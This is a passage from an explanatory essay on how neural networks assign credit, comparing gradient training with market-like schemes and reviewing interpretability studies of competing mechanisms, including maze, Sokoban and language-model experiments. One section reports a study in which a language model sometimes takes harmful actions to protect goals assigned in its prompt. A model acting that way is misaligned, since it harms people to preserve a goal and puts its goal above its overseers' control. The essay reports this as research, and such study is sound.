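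Exact credit is also local, since a gradient measures only the effect of small changes. Suppose a good method needs two parts, and its benefit is proportional to the product of their strengths, u × v. If both strengths are 0.01, each part has a derivative of only 0.01. A cruder method that needs one part, with a derivative of 0.1, starts out growing ten times as fast. According to *exploring the lottery ticket hypothesis*, a post on the Alignment Forum, each part of a circuit becomes more useful as the others develop, so their gradients rise together and the network can improve suddenly. Until then, exact credit may strengthen the cruder method more.

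### Networks with market-like credit

A few researchers have built neural networks that assign credit more like a market does. In the neural bucket brigade, connection strengths serve as the money. Suppose an active unit has a connection of strength 1 to a unit that wins the next competition. With the settings Schmidhuber used, that connection loses 0.5 percent of its strength, or 0.005. If two earlier connections activated the first unit, with contributions of 1.2 and 0.8, they gain 0.003 and 0.002. The connections of losing units don't change.

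Schmidhuber tested this on the exclusive-or problem, in which a network must detect whether exactly one of two inputs is on. With three hidden units, the network found a solution after seeing each pattern about 155 times on average, but a few more rounds of training could ruin most of these solutions. Stable solutions took about 674 presentations of each pattern. With two hidden units, none of the solutions was stable.

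Schmidhuber blamed the problem on competing units often having almost equal inputs. A payment for getting one pattern right could strengthen a unit just enough to make it win on another pattern, where it gave the wrong answer. Gradient descent on the total loss over all patterns would have accounted for that harm.

*Cortical Prediction Markets* (Balduzzi, 2014) models neurons as traders that sell their signals to one another. Ideally, a neuron would earn as much as its signals are worth to the neurons that use them. It can't observe this value, so it relies on feedback connections that record how often it and those neurons fire together. Balduzzi compares this to paying musicians for recorded sales rather than for every download.

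In a simulated tracking task, the network made 243 correct responses per 1,000 time steps when only its output neurons could learn. When the hidden neurons could also learn from feedback, it made 672, and its accuracy rose from 95 to 98 percent. But a neuron could in principle receive feedback without helping, just by firing at the same time as a useful neuron. The experiments used simple tasks and didn't test for this.

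Kickback, the method Balduzzi, Vanchinathan and Buhmann propose, is closer to backpropagation. It multiplies the network's overall error by a unit's influence on the next layer, ignoring effects on later layers. Suppose raising a unit's output by 1 raises one unit in the next layer by 3 and another by 1. If the final output falls by 2 for each increase of 1 in the first and rises by 1 for each increase of 1 in the second, the original unit's total influence on the final output is −6 + 1 = −5. Kickback uses 3 + 1 = 4 instead, so it changes the unit in the wrong direction.

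This provably can't happen in a "coherent" network, in which every unit has a positive total influence on the next layer. On two sets of robotics data, Kickback almost exactly matched backpropagation when the network started out coherent. When the network started with random signs, Kickback often still worked, but in one case it failed to converge and in another the error oscillated. A part that receives credit only for its effect on its neighbors can therefore learn well, provided that what earns it credit also helps the whole.

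*Pruning as a Game* (2025) adds something like bankruptcy to a gradient-trained network. It treats neurons as players, each of which drops out when its redundancy outweighs its contribution. Redundant neurons disappeared during training on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. The test covered only this dataset, but it shows that a designer can add individual penalties and exits to a network that otherwise has neither.

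### When the credit is only an estimate

Much of modern training doesn't use exact gradients of the quantity the designer cares about. In reinforcement learning, a program usually can't differentiate through the world to find how an action changed the reward. Policy-gradient methods, including the one that trained Chang and colleagues' bidders, instead strengthen the actions that came before a reward, even useless ones. Demski compares this to giving a chief executive a share of the quarter's earnings without knowing whether the executive deserves it.

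The errors cancel out on average. Suppose a robot makes each of two optional movements with a probability of one half. One movement raises its chance of success from 40 to 60 percent, and the other does nothing. In a simple version of the method, each success adds 0.5 to the push toward the robot's choice to make or skip each movement. If the probabilities stay fixed for 100 attempts, the useful movement gains a net push of 5 on average and the useless one gains 0, but chance typically shifts either figure by about 3.5. Over 10,000 attempts, the useful movement gains 500 on average, and the typical shift is about 35.

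A useless movement can therefore gain strength by luck, but it can't receive a steady income as a parasite in a classifier system could. Demski adds that the averaging works only if the learner keeps returning to similar situations. A habit strengthened by luck in a rare situation may stay strong for a long time.

#### Learned values

To reduce this noise, many methods train a second component, called a critic, to predict future reward. The policy, the component that chooses actions, then learns from the critic's predictions. This can produce something close to a market bubble. If the critic values a state at 50 when it is worth 10, training strengthens actions that lead there, even when another state is worth 20. More attempts don't cancel this error as they would random noise, because it has the same direction every time.

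Real reward can correct the critic's overestimate. Each visit to the overvalued state provides evidence that the estimate is too high, much as losses eventually bankrupt a bidder that overpays. Until the estimate is corrected, part of the policy is reinforced for reaching that state without raising the reward. The effect is the same as drift, although that part of the policy holds no money.

#### Several losses

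The argument against parasites also assumes a single loss. A sum of several losses still counts as a single loss. The assumption fails when different parts of a system follow different losses, as in a generative adversarial network, where one network produces fake images and another learns to detect them.

Balduzzi, Czarnecki and colleagues (2020), in *Smooth markets*, give a small example of how badly this can go. One learner controls a number a and another controls b, and their profits are

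profit 1 = ab − (ε/2)a²

profit 2 = ab − (ε/2)b²

where ε is small. If either number stayed fixed, the other learner would have a single best choice. But if both start at 1, each profits by raising its own number, which gives the other a reason to raise its number further, and both grow without limit.

The remedy is conservation of money. If profit 2 contains −ab instead of ab, whatever one learner gains from the interaction the other loses. Under simultaneous gradient ascent, a² + b² then changes at the rate −2ε(a² + b²), because the terms from the interaction cancel, so both numbers shrink toward zero. The researchers prove more generally that if all interactions between pairs of learners conserve money in this way, and each profit curves downward strictly enough, the learners converge to a Nash equilibrium whatever their learning rates. (The proof covers continuous learning, and they warn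 that learning in discrete steps needs more care.)

However, the researchers point out that such a market doesn't optimize any single function. Conservation of money makes the market stable but doesn't make the learners serve a common goal.

Programmers can create the same situation inside what looks like a single loss. Standard software has a command that blocks gradients along a chosen path, and the resulting updates may not be the gradient of any function. In one of the paper's examples, two learners stabilized when they learned at the same speed. Slowing one by a factor of eight made the other very sensitive to noise. Popular training methods such as Adam adjust learning speeds automatically.

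#### Routing

Some large networks contain many subnetworks, called experts, and a router that sends each piece of input to only a few of them, so the router has to choose between rivals. If it sent a share of its input to every expert, gradients would indicate which expert should get more. In the 2026 essay's model, each buyer's share grows in proportion to its current size, at a rate that depends on the price the buyer offers. With a learning rate of 0.1 and two experts worth 6 and 5, the better expert needs about 46 steps to grow from 1 percent of the input to half, and it never grows if its share starts at zero.

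When a router picks only some of the experts for an input, the others produce no output, so training can't measure what they would have contributed. An expert that starts slightly ahead gets more training and may keep its position even if another could have become better. This resembles monopoly in an agent economy. Developers often add a loss term that rewards spreading inputs more evenly, which gives neglected experts a chance to improve. But the router can then send inputs to an expert to maintain balance, even when this doesn't help with the task.

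### Exact credit on the wrong data

Even perfect gradients measure effects only on the training data. Suppose a robot should open a door if it holds the key, and in training a chime always sounds when it does. A network computes

readiness = u × key + v × chime

where each signal is 1 when present and 0 when absent, and readiness should be 1. Both weights start at zero. Since the two signals always appear together, the weights have the same gradient at every step, and both end at 0.5. The loss is then zero. If the chime later sounds without the key, readiness is 0.5, just as it is with the key and no chime.

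The chime's weight deserved the credit it received in training, because raising it lowered the loss exactly as much as raising the key's weight did. No improvement in the calculation of credit could have distinguished them. The same problem arises with the network that learns to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. The argument against parasites rules out a gap between a part's credit and the training loss, but it doesn't cover how the network behaves on new data, so Hubinger and colleagues' concern about inner alignment still stands.

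Different training data can help in cases where better credit assignment can't. If training also included cases where the chime sounded without the key and readiness should be 0, the same gradients would drive the chime's weight to 0 and the key's to 1.

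## What studies of trained networks show

Researchers have to infer any competing parts of a trained network from its behavior or from its weights and activations. Four claims are easy to confuse: that a network contains several mechanisms, that the mechanisms compete to determine its output, that each has its own goal, and that each acts to keep or gain influence. Only the first two are true of a spam filter whose rules add points to a message's score or subtract them.

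### A test for shard bids

The online essay *A framework and open questions for game theoretic shard modeling* argues that nobody can quantify shard theory's concepts, which makes shard explanations hard to refute. It proposes giving each shard a bidding strength in each context. In its example, one shard favors eating doughnuts and the other favors being thin.

| Context | Doughnut shard | Thinness shard |
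|---|---|---|
| Doughnut in this room | 10 | 1 |
| Doughnut in the next room | 5 | 1 |
| Mirror in this room | 1 | 10 |

The essay doesn't specify whether strengths from several contexts add or multiply, and the choice can change which shard wins. Suppose the room has a mirror and two neighboring rooms each contain a doughnut. If strengths add, the thinness shard wins by 12 to 11. If they multiply, the doughnut shard wins by 25 to 10. A researcher who chooses the rule after seeing the behavior can explain either outcome.

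When a reader asked what would count against the theory, its author gave the example of a program that looks for cheese in a maze. A model of the program might have one shard for approaching cheese and another for moving to the top-right corner, with distance from the cheese as a context. The model fails if there is "no consistent function from contexts to shard-bids" that predicts the program's behavior. It also fails if the function only lists the move made in each situation, because such a list doesn't compress anything. Even if a model passes, researchers may not find its shards in the network's weights.

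The author also agreed that shards must be reasonably far-sighted, since otherwise one could invent a shard for any behavior. But this requirement assumes from the start that shards have goals, and LawrenceC and others who think shards don't plan can't accept it.

A network could pass the test without having shards. With only two options, its behavior depends on the difference between the two bids, and a single mechanism that measures how attractive the cheese is could produce the same choices.

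### Cheese or corner

The maze example comes from a real experiment. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer, Turner and colleagues (2023) studied a network that had learned to find cheese in mazes where the cheese was always near the top-right corner. When the cheese was somewhere else, the network sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner.

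The researchers examined the square where the two routes separate in about 5,000 mazes. They used three distances to predict whether the network would reach the cheese, and were right 82.4 percent of the time, compared with 71.4 percent for always guessing that it would. One of these, the straight-line distance to the cheese, affected the choice even after the researchers allowed for the number of steps needed to get there. This fits a habit triggered by seeing cheese nearby better than it fits a planner that counts steps.

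About halfway through the network, 11 of its 128 channels (grids of numbers that roughly correspond to the maze) tracked the cheese. The researchers replaced the values in these channels with values from another maze. The network's most likely move changed in 40 percent of cases when the cheese in the other maze was in a different place, compared with 11 percent when it was in the same place. Setting one of 32,768 values by hand often sent the network to the matching part of the maze. Moving the actual cheese worked better, so the network must have other ways of tracking it.

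Mini and colleagues conclude that the network pursues several goals depending on context, but they located part of the mechanism for only one of them. The pull toward the corner might come from a similar representation of a target, or only from a general tendency to move up and right.

### When old values hold back new ones

A larger follow-up comes closer to meeting the proposed test. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 298 networks to reach colored shapes, such as a red cross, in mazes. They then trained many of the networks a second time with a different object. Afterward, they tested each network on 276 pairs of objects, 100 times per pair.

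For each network, the researchers scored every object using the Elo method, which is used to rate chess players. Scores calculated from three quarters of the object pairs predicted which object the network would reach more often in the remaining pairs with 89.7 percent accuracy. Each network's 24 scores could therefore summarize most of the information in its 276 pairwise comparisons.

They also tried to predict preferences from training history alone. Their model simulates how training changes the values of ten features (four colors and six shapes), and it uses the same 57 fitted numbers for all 298 networks. When they fitted it only to networks trained in one stage, it also predicted the preferences of networks trained in two.

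Values from the first stage tended to last through the second. If the two objects shared a feature, the network also learned to value the new object's other feature much less than it otherwise would have. In the model, training raises the values of an object's features only until their total is high enough. The shared feature already supplies part of that total, so the other feature gains less value. This explanation is simpler than supposing that an established shard keeps out a new one.

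| Training | Value of red | Value of cross | Value of diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 7.5 | 5 | 2.5 |
| Red diamond only | 5 | 0 | 5 |

In the middle row, red is already worth 5 when the second stage begins, so only 5 remains to be learned. Red gets half of that too, so the diamond ends up with half the value it would have had without the first stage. The cross keeps its value because no cross appears in the second stage.

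Brown and Young connect their findings to gradient starvation, in which features that already reduce the loss leave little error to drive the learning of other features. They report that a version of their model that ignored the order of the stages did almost as well, so the order explains only a small part of the differences between networks.

### Competing strategies with shared parts

Other researchers have looked for competition between methods of solving a task, mostly in small transformers, the kind of network behind language models. They study in-context learning, in which a network picks up a pattern from its input without any change to its weights.

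In *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning*, Park, Lubana and colleagues (2024) trained two-layer transformers on sequences in which each symbol depends only on the one before it. Four algorithms could predict the next symbol. They differ in whether they count single symbols or pairs, and in whether they use the counts directly or compare them with sources memorized in training. A weighted average of their predictions matched the network's almost exactly. The weights shifted with the amount of training, the variety of the data and the length of the input, sometimes abruptly.

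The researchers describe this as competition between algorithms. But a good match doesn't show that the network runs four separate algorithms. If one algorithm gives a symbol a probability of 80 percent, another gives it 40 percent and the network gives it 60 percent, the network could contain two equally strong circuits or one circuit that calculates something in between.

*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) explains such transitions as a tradeoff between how well a strategy predicts and how complex it is. To simplify, suppose memorizing reduces the loss by 0.01 per sequence but adds 1,000 units of complexity. Memorizing then becomes the better strategy after 100,000 sequences. On this account, the balance shifts as data accumulates, even if the strategies don't affect each other.

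Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) provide stronger evidence in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* because they examined the network's internal mechanisms. Their two-layer transformer is given two labeled handwritten characters and has to label a third that matches one of them. It can find the matching character and copy the label next to it, or it can recall the character's label from training and find that label in the input. These strategies give opposite answers in tests where the two labels are swapped. The matching strategy dominated early in training and the recall strategy later, and both were present for a long period in between.

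Both strategies used the same second layer. After the initial phase of training, replacing the network's second layer with the one from the end of training hardly changed its behavior. The switch between strategies happened in the first layer, whose components changed from reading the previous item to reading the current one.

The slower recall strategy also helped the matching strategy get started. On data that only matching could solve, a new network made almost no progress for a long time, but it learned quickly when the researchers gave it the second layer of a network that had ended up using recall. The two strategies are real and compete, but they aren't separate in the way that two bidders in Hayek3 are, because strengthening one can build parts of the network that the other needs.

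The researchers reproduced these dynamics in a small mathematical model with one loss and no bids, payments or wealth. They added competition by hand, as a penalty for keeping the first-layer parts of both strategies. The model suggested that the matching strategy would last if it were as accurate as recall in the long run, because it develops faster. To test this, the researchers made the matching character an exact copy of the third character instead of a different drawing of it. The matching strategy then persisted, as predicted, and the same change worked in a 12-layer network.

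It is less clear how separate the parts are in language models trained on ordinary text. *Where Knowledge Collides* (Pham, Borkakoty and Hou, 2026) studied models that had stored contradictory facts about the same subject. The results suggest that distinct circuits may hold the competing facts and that the final layers often resolve the conflict. But components specialized for one of the facts were far more common when the subject was invented than when it was real.

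### Learned search in Sokoban

In Sokoban, a player pushes boxes onto targets in a small warehouse. Boxes can't be pulled, so a careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a network that had learned the game from reward, with no built-in planning algorithm or model of the game. They counted the network as planning only if it formed plans, evaluated them by predicting their consequences, and acted on them.

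Simple classifiers could read the network's plan from its internal state, including the direction in which it would later push a box off each square. The network built its plans forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, and it sometimes abandoned a route that turned out to be blocked. The plans also improved when the researchers made the network wait before moving.

To test whether the network used these plans, the researchers built levels with a short route and a long one, then altered the network's internal state to favor the long one. Depending on the layer, this made the player take the long route in 90 to 99 percent of attempts and sent a box along the long route in 56 to 81 percent. Random changes of similar size succeeded in at most about a third of attempts.

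Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out much of how a similar network does this. They found 59 channels that store future moves. Stopping these channels from carrying information between steps reduced the solve rate by 57.6 percent, compared with 10.5 percent for the 37 other channels.

When two routes require pushing a box in different directions from the same square, the direction with the stronger activation suppresses the other. The researchers tested this in a level with two equally good routes. Normally, only one route soon remained active, but both stayed active after the researchers removed the connections between the two directions.

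This is the most auction-like mechanism in these studies, but the competing plans are only different ways to reach the same goal. The channel for pushing a box down doesn't represent a general preference for moving down, and whichever plan needs that move uses it.

Taufeeque and colleagues argue that the network as a whole is an inner optimizer whose values differ slightly from the reward it was trained on. Each step reduces the reward by 0.1, but the activations that represent a plan don't reflect its length. The network usually takes the shorter route because a shorter plan connects a box to a target sooner, and the researchers used this to make it take a longer route.

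The evidence for search is strong, and the main findings held in four other networks with different random starting weights. It is more debatable whether these activations count as an explicitly represented objective, as Hubinger and colleagues' definition requires. Either way, gradient descent produced one planner here, not a population of planners competing for control.

### Conflicts in language models

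Something close to the test for shard bids now exists for a language model. Jaipersaud and Creager (2026), in *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals*, gave Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct 252 conflicts in which it could preserve a goal only by doing something harmful. They had already obtained a score for the importance of each goal by asking the model to compare goals with one another, and a score for the severity of each harm in the same way. They then predicted the model's choices with the formula

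preference for the harmful act = α + β₁ × importance − β₂ × severity

A short, consistent function with three fitted numbers explained about 56 percent of the variation in conflicts that the researchers had left out of the fitting. Learning a separate effect for each of the 14 goals and 18 harms raised this to 81 percent, so the simpler function captures much of the behavior but not all of it.

The experiment involves protecting goals, but the goals came from the prompt and the model as a whole made the choice. Importance and severity could both be inputs to one calculation. In the most realistic version, where the model had to find the relevant facts in a simulated mailbox, it took the harmful action in only 2.8 percent of runs. In 84 percent of runs, it neither took that action nor refused.

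Che and Wu (2026), in *Constitutional Value Potentials*, looked inside five models for signs of ten values, such as honesty, privacy and helpfulness. They gave each value a position on a scale and predicted which of two values a response would favor with the formula

margin = (position of value A − position of value B) × z

where z is a number read from the model's activations. For pairs of values whose outcomes they hadn't used in fitting the positions, average scores ranged from 0.69 to 0.81, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In one model, they also changed the activations directly. This moved the balance between two values by an average of 42.8 points in the intended direction, compared with 3.2 for random changes.

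If harmlessness is at 3, honesty at 1 and helpfulness at −2, then when z is 2, harmlessness beats honesty by 4 and honesty beats helpfulness by 6. If z falls to 1, both margins halve. A single number therefore scales the margin in every conflict, whereas ten independent bidders could each change their own bids. Adding a second number helped little in the pairs the researchers tested. This counts against the idea of ten separate value-shards. However, the method did worse on conflicts such as honesty against privacy, where it sometimes got the order wrong, so the shared scale may miss something that matters in those conflicts.

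Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Choose Sides*, tested eight models on contradictory instructions from a developer and a user. For example, one might ask for an answer in JSON, a data format, and the other for plain prose. Llama-3.1-8B followed the developer in only 10 percent of conflicts. A classifier using the model's activations from before it began to answer predicted which side would win with 97 percent accuracy (averaged over the two outcomes). Predictions based only on the type of conflict and the style of the instructions were 80 percent accurate.

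The direction in the model's activations that best separated the two outcomes had little effect on which one occurred. On four of the conflicts, pushing the activations in that direction raised the rate at which the model followed the developer from 13.2 percent to only 15.6 percent. Pushing them along an average of four separately fitted directions raised it to 53 percent. A signal that predicts the winner may therefore reflect the decision without helping to cause it.

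In *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026) provide the best evidence for an internal goal. They gave a model multi-step programming tasks and found 122 attention heads (components that move information between places in the text) whose output represents the next step. When they copied this output from a Python program into a C++ program, the model performed the same operation in C++ in up to 96 percent of cases, so the representation specifies which operation to perform but not how to perform it.

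The model repeatedly rereads the task in the prompt and compares it with the code written so far, rather than carrying this goal forward from word to word. When the researchers changed what a larger set of 250 heads read from the task description, the model switched to a different step about 94 percent of the time. The same heads represent each step in turn, so no step has its own part of the network or a store of influence that could grow. Goals that training has put into the weights might work differently.

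### Competition or addition

These studies support the four claims to very different degrees.

| Study | Several mechanisms | Competition for the output | Separate goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mini and colleagues | One found, one inferred | Yes, in behavior | Partly, for cheese |
| Brown and Young | Not tested | Yes, in behavior | Only preferences of the whole network |
| Park and colleagues | Suggested by outputs | Suggested by outputs | No |
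| Singh and colleagues | Yes, with shared parts | Yes | No |
| Bush and colleagues; Taufeeque and colleagues | Yes, for rival plans | Yes | No, the plans share one |
| Jaipersaud and Creager | Not tested | Yes, in behavior | Only goals given to the whole model |
| Che and Wu | Doubtful | Yes, in behavior | No |
| Balp-Straffon and colleagues | Not shown | Yes, between instructions | No |
| Sen Sharma and colleagues | One set of heads for all steps | Not the main question | Yes, but reread from the prompt |

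None of them shows a part of a network acting to keep or gain influence.

Most of this competition can also be interpreted as just addition. Parts of a network add to the scores of possible outputs, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. If two outputs have scores of 2 and 1, their probabilities are 73 and 27 percent. Raising the lower score to 2 makes both probabilities 50 percent. The first output becomes less likely even though the parts that favor it contribute as much as before. Training then adjusts every contribution according to its effect on the same loss.

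On this reading, calling the contributions "bids" adds no prediction. One can often translate the results into economic terms, since prices can equal gradients, but different results would translate equally well. A real economy has more specific consequences, such as those in a Hayek machine, where a bidder that overpays has less to spend later and its payment goes to whoever acted before it. None of these studies reports a part of a network that loses influence by using it, or one that passes influence back to the part that set up its contribution.

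In the Sokoban network, however, directions compete in a stronger sense than by adding to the same total. Specific connections let one direction suppress another, and removing these connections ended the competition while leaving both plans in place. This mechanism selects a winner, as an auction does, but has no equivalent of the winner's payment.
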